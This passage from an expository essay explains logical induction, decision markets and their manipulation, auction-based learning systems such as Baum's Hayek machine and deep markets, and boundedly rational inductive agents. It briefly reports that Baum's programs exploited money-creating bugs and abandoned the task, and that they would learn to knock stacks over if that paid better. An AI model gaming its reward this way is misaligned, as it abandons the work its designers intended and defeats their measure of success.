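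Hacking relaxed the requirement so that a reasoner's probabilities need not respect an implication until the reasoner has established it. This permits uncertainty about pi, but it doesn't tell the reasoner what to believe in the meantime. Someone who is 99% sure, for no reason, that a very remote digit is a 9 hasn't violated any implication they know about. Savage thought a sensible reasoner would go by how often similar claims are true, which suggests about 10% for a digit of pi.

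Dutch books run into the same problem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the bookmaker in Bruno de Finetti's version of the argument only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A bookmaker who has computed that the digit is a 3 can sell the reasoner a share in "the digit is a 7" for ten cents, knowing that it will pay nothing. Only a logically omniscient reasoner, one that knows every consequence of what it knows, is safe from every such bookmaker. Hacking, and later the philosopher Ellery Eells, called for a weaker version of the test.

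It is easy to design a reasoner that eventually gives a probability of 1 to every theorem and to nothing else. It could start every sentence at 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. But its probabilities would be no guide to whether an unproved sentence is true. Besides coherence, Gaifman wanted a reasoner to approach certainty that a general claim is always true as it sees more and more instances of the claim. In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable process can approach beliefs that meet this demand, avoid extreme probabilities for unproved sentences, and satisfy even a weak form of coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's demand about general claims.

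### Sentences, proofs and worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the Dutch book test but required the reasoner to withstand only betting strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out.

In logical induction, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 every day for each sentence on a list. The sentences belong to a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone can buy or sell shares at the published prices. The price of sentence $\phi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the reasoner's probability for $\phi$ on that day. The published prices record what the reasoner already believes, as distinct from what it could work out. Most people believe that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" without hesitation, but they would have to count if the sentence contained fifteen ones.

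Proofs come from the deductive process, a separate computable procedure that produces a finite set of sentences each day, $D_1, D_2, D_3$ and so on, and never withdraws one. For example, $D_n$ could contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof at most $n$ characters long. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner's task is to set good prices for sentences long before their proofs appear.

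To value shares in the meantime, we need to know what might still be true. Here, a world is a labeling of every sentence as true or false. A world is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, if a sentence is true, its negation must be false, and "A or B" must be true exactly when at least one of A and B is. A plausible world can still be mathematically impossible. Until the deductive process settles the 87,653rd digit of pi, that digit is 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others. The plausible worlds are the possibilities that a reasoner without logical omniscience can be uncertain about.

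### Traders and their orders

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy covers some set of sentences and has a formula for each one that determines how many shares to buy or sell, based on that day's prices and earlier ones. For example, a trader might buy the cheaper of a sentence and its double negation and sell the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the difference in price.

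In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. Overall, the trader gains $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false, but only 53 cents if it is true, because the trader then has to pay $1 on the share it sold.

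Traders have to meet two conditions. First, the program has to produce its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Its running time can grow like $n^2$ or $n^3$, for example, but it can't double each day. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a trader efficiently computable. They chose polynomial time partly for convenience, and a stricter limit would give a faster but less capable reasoner.

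Second, the size of each order must be a continuous function of the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the order. This matters because sentences can refer to the market itself. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would place an order at every price. But a trader whose orders are continuous, and which buys at one price and sells at another, must place no order at some price in between.

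### What counts as exploitation

At the end of each day, every plausible world puts a value on everything a trader has bought and sold so far, counting each share as worth one dollar or nothing and including the cash the trader has paid and received. If $T_i$ is the trader's order on day $i$ and $\mathbb{W}$ stands for a world, these valuations form the set

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day } n\,\Big\}.$$

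The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. This means the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, in any plausible world on any day, while its possible gains have no limit.

Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 100. On day 99, the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those the trader is down $49.50, the most it can ever lose. On day 100, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is $50 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. The trader exploits the market because its gains keep growing while its possible loss is limited.

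Now suppose the trader buys a share a day, at 50 cents, in a sentence that the deductive process will never prove or refute. Its gains grow forever in worlds where the sentence is true, but its losses grow forever in worlds where it is false. This is a gamble and doesn't count as exploitation.

A trader can exploit the market without ever collecting any money, though. If the price of that undecidable sentence were one half on the first day, one quarter on the second, one eighth on the third and so on, buying a share every day would cost less than a dollar in total, while the shares' possible value would grow without limit. The price of such a sentence therefore can't fall towards zero that quickly. Traders can also profit from the relations between such sentences. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all, and the deductive process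 then proves "A or B". In every plausible world, the shares are now worth at least 10 dollars, even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

A market satisfies Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. This is much weaker than requiring the market to be safe from every Dutch book. A slow program might profit by proving a theorem that the fast ones haven't, and even a fast program can make some money, as long as its profits are bounded.

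### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any deductive process, there is a computable list of prices that no efficient trader can beat. This isn't obvious, because there are infinitely many such traders. Their proof gives an algorithm that combines all the traders into one and then sets prices that this combined trader can't beat.

The algorithm begins by listing the traders. No general method can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. Each day, it uses a program's strategy if the program produces a valid one within its limit; otherwise, that trader does nothing for the day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, along with many useless ones. The tenth trader starts on day 10, the eleventh on day 11, and so on, so the algorithm handles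 only finitely many at once.

Next, the algorithm limits what each trader can lose. If a trader has a budget of 10 dollars and is 7 dollars down in its worst plausible world, it has 3 dollars left there. If today's order could lose 6 dollars in that world, the algorithm halves the whole order. A trader that has lost its whole budget in some plausible world must stop trading permanently. Gains that count in every plausible world give a trader more to spend.

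Nobody can know in advance how much a successful trader will need to risk, so the algorithm runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. If a trader never risks losing as much as 50 dollars, a 50-dollar budget doesn't affect it. So if some trader exploits the market, at least one of its copies does too.

The algorithm then adds all the copies together into a pool. It multiplies the orders of trader $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$, so that traders further down the list and copies with larger budgets count for less. The most that the whole pool can lose is

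$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

If any copy exploited the market, it would contribute a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains to the pool, while all the other copies together could lose at most 2 dollars. The pool would then exploit the market too. The algorithm therefore only needs to stop the pool from exploiting the market to stop every trader from doing so.

It does this by looking at the pool's strategy before setting the day's prices. Suppose the pool trades in a single sentence. Any price can be adjusted by adding the number of shares the pool would buy at that price, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between 0 and 1. Because the pool's orders vary continuously with the price, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one price unchanged. The theorem also guarantees an unchanged set of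 prices when the pool trades in many sentences at once and its order for each depends on the prices of all the others.

At such a fixed point, the pool either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at a dollar, or sells it at zero. For example, if the pool would buy $0.7 - x$ shares at price $x$, the fixed point is 70 cents, where it buys none. If it would buy $2 - x$ shares, it buys at every price, so the fixed point is a dollar, where it buys one share that can't make a profit. In all three cases, the pool makes no profit in any world.

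A computer can't always find the fixed point exactly, so the algorithm tries one list of fractional prices after another until it finds one at which the pool can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The pool's total gain over all days is then at most a dollar, so neither the pool nor any trader in it exploits the market. The search always ends, but it is far too slow to use in practice.

As in Carol and Dan's market, the resulting price is the one at which the traders who want to buy a sentence balance those who want to sell it. A trader that keeps losing runs out of budget and stops affecting the price.

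### Selling a sentence and its negation

Suppose a sentence and its negation both cost 60 cents. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes one dollar and keeps 20 cents. This profit doesn't depend on which sentence is true, so the trader doesn't have to wait for a proof. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the trade every day, gaining without limit and risking nothing, so a logical inductor can't leave the prices there forever.

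A small change makes this strategy allowable and shows that the mispricing must shrink to zero. Let $e$ be the amount by which the two prices together exceed a dollar, and let the trader sell $e$ shares of each sentence, or none if the total is a dollar or less. Its orders now vary continuously with the prices. At 60 cents each, it sells a fifth of a share of each sentence and makes 4 cents. In general it makes $e^2$ dollars a day and never loses money. The criterion requires the sum of these gains over all days to stay finite, which is possible only if $e$ shrinks towards zero. A second trader, which buys both sentences when they cost less than a dollar together, rules out a lasting shortfall in the same way. The sum of the two prices must therefore converge to a dollar, as the probability axioms require.

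The pool as a whole gains almost nothing, so the seller's profit is a loss for the traders that kept the two prices too high, and their budgets limit how much they can lose. If the seller is tenth on the list, its copies have a combined weight of 1/1024. The rest of the pool can lose at most 2 dollars and the pool as a whole can gain at most one, so the seller's weighted profit can't exceed 3 dollars, which is about 3,000 dollars at full size. At 4 cents a day, reaching that limit would take more than 200 years, so the algorithm guarantees the correction, but it could take a very long time.

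### Betting on a digit of pi

The second trade involves risk. A trader buys any sentence of the form "the $n$th digit of pi is 7" that costs less than 9 cents. To keep its orders continuous, it buys a full share at 8 cents or less, and a smaller fraction of a share the closer the price is to 9 cents.

The digits have to be ones that the traders can't calculate. A polynomial-time program can compute the $n$th digit of pi by day $n$, so suppose that the sentence traded on day $n$ is about a much later digit, such as digit $2^n$. The deductive process will eventually settle that sentence, but not for a long time.

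If a tenth of the digits that the trader bets on are 7s, then a thousand shares at 8 cents cost 80 dollars and pay out about 100. If the trader bought a share every day, its unsettled bets would pile up faster than the deductive process could settle them, and its possible losses would have no limit, because there would be plausible worlds in which all of those bets lost. So it buys one share and waits until the deductive process has worked out that digit before buying another.

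The trader can still have bad luck. The chance that 13 random digits in a row contain no 7s is about one in four, and at 8 cents a share that would use up a budget of one dollar. But as long as the proportion of 7s settles at a tenth, the trader's average profit settles at no less than 2 cents a share, so its total losses are limited. A copy with a large enough budget will survive them and go on to make unlimited gains.

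The price of these sentences therefore can't stay at 8 cents or less. Each time the trader buys, the algorithm has to find a price at which other traders will sell it the shares, and on average those traders lose money. As their budgets run out, the price rises. Another trader buys whenever the price is 9.9 cents or less, and others sell whenever it is above 10.1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such sentences approaches 10 cents, provided that the digits are hard to predict. If there were a fast way to tell which digits were 7s, a trader that used it would also be on the list, and its trades would push the prices away from 10 cents.

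The algorithm includes every fast program, and some of those programs make money by betting against prices that treat some digits of pi as more common than others, or that give a sentence and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1. The algorithm contains no explicit rules against these mistakes.

### Programs without beliefs or goals

Carol and Dan fully fit the standard model of an agent. Each has a probability for the event and a utility function, the logarithm of wealth, and bets to maximise expected utility. If they obey the probability axioms, they already know every theorem, so they can't help explain how a reasoner could be uncertain about logic.

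The traders in a logical inductor need none of this. A trader can be a short program that sells whenever two numbers add up to more than one. It doesn't need to assign probabilities or want money. Profit is only a measure, which the algorithm uses to decide how large an order to let through and Garrabrant and colleagues use to define the criterion. Most of the programs on the list trade senselessly or not at all. They count as subagents only in that they make bids.

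The reasoner's belief is the market price, which may not match the view of any trader. If half the pool's money would push the price of a conjecture up to 90 cents and the other half would push it down to 30, the reasoner's probability could be 60%, even if no trader treats 60% as correct. The price also depends on the order in which the traders are listed, because the order affects their starting weights, which work like a prior, as in the Kelly market. Two logical inductors that list the same traders in different orders may never agree about a sentence that can't be proved or refuted.

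Prices improve because traders with bad strategies lose their money and therefore their influence. Unlike the subagents on Wentworth's committee, the traders cannot veto this.

The algorithm also makes no decisions, as Garrabrant and colleagues say plainly. It has no preference for true sentences over false ones or for high prices over low ones, and it doesn't even choose which questions it works on. If someone offers a million dollars for one digit of pi, the algorithm prices a sentence about that digit in the same way, and at the same speed, as it would without the offer.

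## Markets that choose actions

A logical inductor can put a price on any claim, including a claim about what would happen if an agent took some action. The agent could therefore make decisions by opening a market for each available action, on how well things will turn out if it takes that action, and then taking the action with the highest price. Economists call this a decision market. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes it as a set of conditional markets, one for each action, and a decision rule that turns their final prices into a choice.

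### Bets that never settle

Suppose a company will launch either product A or product B. A share in A pays one dollar if the company launches A and it succeeds. If the company launches B instead, the market cancels all bets on A and refunds the money, because nobody will find out how A would have done. Shares in B work the same way.

Say A trades at 60 cents and B at 40, so the company launches A. If B really had an 80% chance of success, the traders who sold it at 40 cents priced it far too low. But as long as their bets keep the company from launching B, they get their money back and can make the same mistake next year. When traders bet on digits of pi, by contrast, those with bad strategies run out of money and the prices improve.

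A trader who knew that B was underpriced could buy it until its price passed 60 cents. But the power to change the decision also gives traders a reason to distort prices. Suppose A has an 80% chance of success and trades at 80 cents, while B has a 60% chance and trades at 30 cents. An informed trader can't profit from A, whose price is correct, or from B, which the company won't launch. So just before the market closes, the trader sells A until its price falls to 50 cents and buys B until its price reaches 60. The company then launches B, the worse product. The market cancels the sales of A, and the trader keeps shares in B that cost between 30 and 60 cents each and are worth 60 on average.

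Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that this problem is general. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, and traders deal with an automated market maker (a program that always quotes a price), an agent can always benefit from exaggerating. Manipulation is cheap because the manipulator loses no money on a false price for an action that nobody takes, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out.

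Even a single paid expert can have bad incentives. Suppose the company pays its expert one dollar minus the square of the forecasting error, but only for the product it launches. An honest expert expects to earn 76 cents if the company launches a product with a 60% chance of success and 91 cents if it launches one with a 10% chance, because near-certain failure is easier to predict. The expert earns more by calling the good product hopeless so that the company launches the bad one. Othman and Sandholm proved that no payment rule that treats success and failure symmetrically gives the expert the right incentives here, but they constructed an asymmetric rule that works for a single expert.

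In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues worked out how to fix this problem in markets by choosing actions at random. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, however bad its forecast, and scales up the gains and losses on unlikely actions to match. If the company launches B only one time in 100, it multiplies all gains and losses on B by 100 when it does. On average, traders then earn what they would if every market always settled, so honest forecasts pay best. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets*, traders don't need to know the decision rule as long as they trust that it never rules out an action.

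The drawback, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes, is that the decision maker must sometimes take the action with the worse forecast. If A has an 80% chance of success and B has 60%, launching B one time in 100 lowers the company's overall chance from 80% to 79.8%. Launching B one time in 10,000 lowers it even less, but the bets on B then have to be 10,000 times their normal size. The company also has to launch B whenever the draw selects it, because traders who suspect the company will overrule the draw have their old incentives back. Some actions are too harmful to take even rarely, such as amputating a healthy leg to keep a hospital's forecasters honest. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still says that using such markets for real decisions "appears to be a hard problem".

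### Selling the right to act

Another approach is to auction the right to act. The program that bids the most acts and collects whatever reward follows. Only the winner has money at stake, so there are no bets on untaken actions to cancel.

The computer scientist John Holland described an early market of this kind, the bucket brigade, in 1985. Simple rules of the form "in this situation, do that" bid for control at each step, and the winner pays its bid to the winner of the previous step. A rule can therefore make money without collecting a reward itself, by creating a situation in which another rule bids highly for control.

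Holland's systems let several rules be active at once and share the reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) argue in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that this was the systems' main flaw, because a rule could profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm. The systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

Eric Baum's alternative was the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices coordinate knowledge that no central planner could collect. Each auction sells the whole world to one program, which pays the previous owner. Only the owner can act, and it collects both the reward and the next buyer's payment. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself.

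Baum and Durdanovic give the bids from a run on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides toy cars around a grid until a marked car can get out. The reward for solving this particular puzzle was 13. Each program simulated its own moves, calculated the resulting position's value, and bid that amount or all its wealth, whichever was less. The winners' accounts, leaving out small taxes, were as follows.

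| Auction | Winner | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 and 5 | A1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

The first three programs never touched the reward, but each made a profit by leaving the puzzle closer to a solution. The last program won twice in a row, solved the puzzle and lost money, because it had bid slightly too much. (It made a profit on other puzzles.)

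The programs begin as random code. A program with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy its starting capital and takes a share of the copy's profits. Every program pays a small tax on the computing it uses, and the machine deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

The main test was Blocks World, where the machine has to copy a stack of coloured blocks using three other stacks. It gets no reward until it has copied the whole stack and declared that it is done. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes an earlier version that could solve problems of any size, but only with extra rewards for partial progress. Baum and Durdanovic removed those rewards. After about a week of training on a 450 MHz processor, their best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks 200 blocks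 high. Over a thousand programs had settled into three roles. A few cleared wrong blocks off the stack, most added correct ones, and some declared the job done.

These programs could call a built-in function that counted the correct blocks, which is most of what they needed to judge progress. Without it, the machine reached about 50 blocks. It still did much better than other methods. A neural network with the same function reached only eight blocks, and genetic programming, which breeds whole programs by mutation and recombination, reached four or five. On Rush Hour, the Hayek machine solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across all its runs, while genetic programming solved none. On Rubik's cube, it made progress for a few days and then stopped because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation.

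Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke their own rules by picking winners at random, in proportion to their bids, and the machine then never got beyond six blocks. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to combine such an auction with Chen's remedy, though passing over the highest bidder one time in 100 would be a much milder change, and Baum and Durdanovic don't report trying it. When bugs in the code let programs create money, the programs exploited the bugs and stopped cooperating on the puzzles.

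### Why bids approach values

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, reduce these systems to a loop that they call a deep market:

1. Every program observes the current state and makes a bid, which can't exceed its wealth.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner.
3. It acts, which changes the state.
4. It collects any reward, and the loop begins again with the new state for sale.

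Suppose one move would bring a reward of 10. A program that wins with a bid of 1 and makes that move gains 9. Another program could bid 2 for the same move and still gain 8, so competition pushes the price up towards 10. A program that bids 11 loses money each time it wins, until it can no longer afford to win. Once the price is near 10, any program that can bring about this state can sell it for about 10, so the price of the state before it rises too. Prices stop changing when each bid equals the reward from the winner's move plus the next bid. The bid for a state then equals all the reward still to come from it, even though each program looked only one sale ahead. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* had already listed this as one of three benefits of the price mechanism.

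But the price only rises this far if there are close rivals. A program with a unique skill can win with a bid far below the true value, and if winners pay what they bid, bidding low increases its profit. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) trained bidders to maximise their own profits in a chain of states with a reward at the end. When there were no duplicate bidders and winners paid their own bids, the bidders learned to bid almost nothing.

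Chang and colleagues used a Vickrey auction instead, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best bid is the true value, whatever the others do. The winner's profit is

$$r + \gamma\,b_{\text{next}} - b_{\text{second}},$$

where $r$ is the reward from its move, $b_{\text{next}}$ is the highest bid in the next auction, $b_{\text{second}}$ is the second-highest bid in this one, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Chang and colleagues proved that the auctions have a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no bidder can improve on by changing only its own) in which every bid equals the total reward the group can expect if that bidder moves now and the group acts optimally afterwards. At this equilibrium, the auctions choose the best possible actions.

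In these auctions, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. A buyer can therefore overbid without paying more, which inflates the price of every earlier state. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues gave each bidder a clone with the same abilities, so that the top two bids should match.

The auction can also have bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one bidder and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays the second's bid of 0 and gains 1. The second could only win by paying 100, so neither has a reason to change. Chang and colleagues argue that clones help here too, by adding competition. The bad equilibrium survives if the clones also bid 0. But if a clone uses the same bidding rule as the original, as in one of their experiments, both bid 100 and the winner pays 100 for something worth 1.

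In the researchers' simplest test, with four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, cloned bidders learned to bid closest to the true values. When they switched the reward from one goal to another in a two-room task, the auction adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. But the researchers did not prove that learning leads to the good equilibrium.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh go further, but they ran no experiments. They propose a wide market, in which programs own and trade separate parts of the world, such as quantities of iron ore, so that no single program has to value everything. They assume an algorithm that can find prices for many goods at once, which is often intractable. They prove that a deep market can reproduce the calculations of a trained neural network, but not that a market could learn them. They also argue that markets could improve almost any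 part of a learning system, because a trader could profit by improving it, but they acknowledge that this needs formal results. They leave open whether the markets converge at all.

They also suggested building markets out of language models, and Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) have since tried it in *Economy of Minds*. Their bidders are copies of one model with different instructions. Each newcomer's bid is fixed just above its highest rival's in the first auction it enters, which guarantees it one trial. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 51.9% working alone. Markets built from the same model averaged 43.9%, though the best run scored 57%. On questions about company finances, the market averaged 52.5%, against 45% for a single agent with all the tools. Removing the auction lowered this average to 48%, while no longer replacing bankrupt agents with corrected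 versions lowered it to 26%. On that task, most of the benefit seems to come from weeding out and rewriting bad instructions, and only a little from the bidding.

### Promises and tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, looked for a standard of rational choice that does not assume logical omniscience. An agent could take whichever action has the highest expected utility according to a logical inductor, but, as in a decision market, the estimates for untaken actions would never be tested. Randomising would help, but they don't think rationality should require it.

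"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" describes a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. In each round, the agent picks one option from a finite list, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given. The agent also considers a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, the output of each hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a predicted reward. If the predicted reward is higher than the agent's estimate, the agent is said to reject the hypothesis in that round.

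The agent tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. A test set $M$ is a set of rounds in which the agent did so, and the hypothesis's record after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $h_t$ is the promise. A BRIA has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
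- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or the hypothesis has a test set on which its record, checked at the rounds of rejection, falls without limit.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid rejecting anything by always estimating 1. Together, the conditions force the agent to find good options, because its estimates must keep up with the rewards promised by every hypothesis that proves accurate, and it must then earn what it estimates.

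Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can have either a sure 0.6 or the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The digits soon become too remote to calculate. A BRIA considers the hypothesis "take the 0.6", which correctly predicts a reward of 0.6 every time. Its record therefore stays at zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimates are at least 0.6, and its average reward has to match those estimates. If it can't predict the digits, choosing them yields only 0.5 on average, so it must take the sure 0.6 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

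Another hypothesis might recommend the digit and promise 0.7. The agent has to keep testing it, but the reward falls short of the promise by 0.2 on average, so the agent can justifiably reject it. If the sure option paid only 0.4, a hypothesis could recommend the digit and promise 0.49. The reward would exceed that promise on average, and the agent would have to learn to take the digit.

In the second example, the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and an offer that pays 1 if the agent's program declines it and 0 if the program accepts. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice. If it were going to decline, it would know the offer was worth 1 and accept; if it were going to accept, it would know the offer was worth 0 and decline. So no agent that chooses deterministically can satisfy the standard theory here. A BRIA avoids this problem because it doesn't have to work out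 what the declined offer would have paid. The hypothesis "take the 0.5" yields the reward it predicts, whereas any hypothesis that recommends the offer yields 0 when tested. The agent therefore learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

A common alternative is to minimise regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best it could have had. On this offer, an agent that doesn't randomise always has high regret. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a case where minimising regret is a mistake. Option 1 pays $1/4 + p/2$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent takes option 1, and option 2 pays $p/4$ more. An agent that minimises regret always takes option 2 and earns 0.25 with no regret, although always taking option 1 would earn 0.75 with a regret of 0.25.

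A hypothesis can adjust its promise to the round, so the agent doesn't count a low reward against a hypothesis that promised 0.2 and delivered 0.2. It would be simpler to drop promises and follow whichever hypothesis had earned the highest rewards, but then a good hypothesis would look bad if the agent happened to test it only in rounds where every option was poor.

### An auction that meets both conditions

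Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays the bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis starts with no wealth but gets an allowance each round, which might be $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$.

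No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the allowances paid out. With this schedule, the allowances total about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round. Each hypothesis's total allowance still grows without limit over time, so the agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis only if that hypothesis keeps running out of money by making promises it doesn't keep.

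Testing can be extremely slow. The tenth hypothesis on the list would need more than $10^{25}$ rounds to save 0.6 from its allowance. Replacing $n$ with $\sqrt n$ in the formula cuts this to under a thousand rounds, but allows the agent to overestimate by an average of about 0.003 per round after a million rounds. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

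Suppose a fast program can find an option in each round that guarantees at least some amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward will, in the long run, be at least the average guaranteed amount. A BRIA that can always walk away with a known sum may therefore lose money while it learns, but nobody can keep taking money from it. If an option's payoffs are unpredictable to the agent but have a known average, the BRIA's long-run average reward will also be at least that average.

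### Two BRIAs in the same game

The theory narrows down the outcome less when two BRIAs play against each other. Suppose they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which shows that many outcomes are possible. If a pattern of joint play gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves with a fixed action, some pair of BRIAs will end up playing arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, both players always get at least the guaranteed amount in the long run.

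Cooperation is therefore possible, even though neither agent considers future rounds. In the construction behind the proof, both agents could estimate 0.6 and cooperate in nearly every round. In rare test rounds, one agent tries out hypotheses that promise more than 0.6 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 would get 1 in an ordinary round, but it gets only 0.3 in a test round, so the agent has grounds to reject it. The coverage condition permits these tests even though they are unrepresentative. The theorem shows that some pairs of BRIAs cooperate, not that BRIAs will cooperate in general.

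### Where the rewards come from

A BRIA can lose reward by disregarding the future. Suppose that in every odd-numbered round it can take 0.6, after which the next round pays nothing, or take 0.5, after which the next round pays 1. A hypothesis that takes the 0.6 and predicts each round's payoff exactly is always accurate. A BRIA must therefore learn to take the 0.6, and it averages 0.3 per round when it could have averaged 0.75. A deep market can avoid this loss, because a program that takes the 0.5 can sell the next round for up to 1. But nobody has proved a coverage guarantee for deep markets. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh list such a proof as future work.

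In all of these systems, someone outside the system sets the reward that brings money in. Baum and Durdanovic chose to pay for copied stacks, and their programs would have learned to knock stacks over if that had paid better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest replacing the reward with "consumers" who bid for the states they like, but someone still has to decide what the consumers like and how much money each one gets.

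The auctions can replace a central planner, since no program needs a model of the whole task, but they don't replace the utility function as the measure of what is worth having. At Chang and colleagues' equilibrium, the bidders together choose exactly what a single maximiser of the same reward would choose. Wentworth's pizza agent, which can't rank pepperoni against mushroom, couldn't use any of these auctions until somebody had valued both toppings on one scale.

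## Valuing things without a utility function over complete worlds

Standard theory gives every outcome a number, and an outcome is naturally understood as a complete description of how everything turns out. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that a rational agent needs coherent expected values for the events it can think about, such as "I go for a swim", but doesn't need a function that scores complete descriptions. He considers this view conservative because the agent still prefers whatever has the higher expected value, and he says the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had most of these insights decades earlier.

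Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, the utility function assigns each world a number, and a program can compute that number. If the universe is made of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to identify beauty from the arrangement of quarks. Demski later said that he had made the view more extreme than necessary, partly by including computability.

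### A button that can always wait

Suppose an agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 regardless of the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. Delaying by a day does no harm, but an agent that always delays gets −10.

We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day of the press. A program that computes utility can run for any finite time, but it must eventually stop with an answer that is accurate to within, say, 1. If we give it the string of all zeros, it must print a number between −11 and −9. By then it has read only finitely many digits, perhaps the first million. Now we give it a million zeros followed by a 1. It reads the same million digits and prints the same number, but the correct answer is 10. So no program can compute this utility function.

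A defender of reductive utility could reply that such preferences are irrational because they can leave an agent without a best plan. If pressing the button on day $n$ were worth $10 - 1/n$, pressing a day later would always be better, but never pressing would be worst. Demski would rather not rule out preferences that people might have, and would accept an agent that limits its losses without finding a perfect plan. The preference doesn't seem absurd, since wanting a language never to die out has a similar structure. No finite stretch of history can confirm that it never will.

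### Averaging over events

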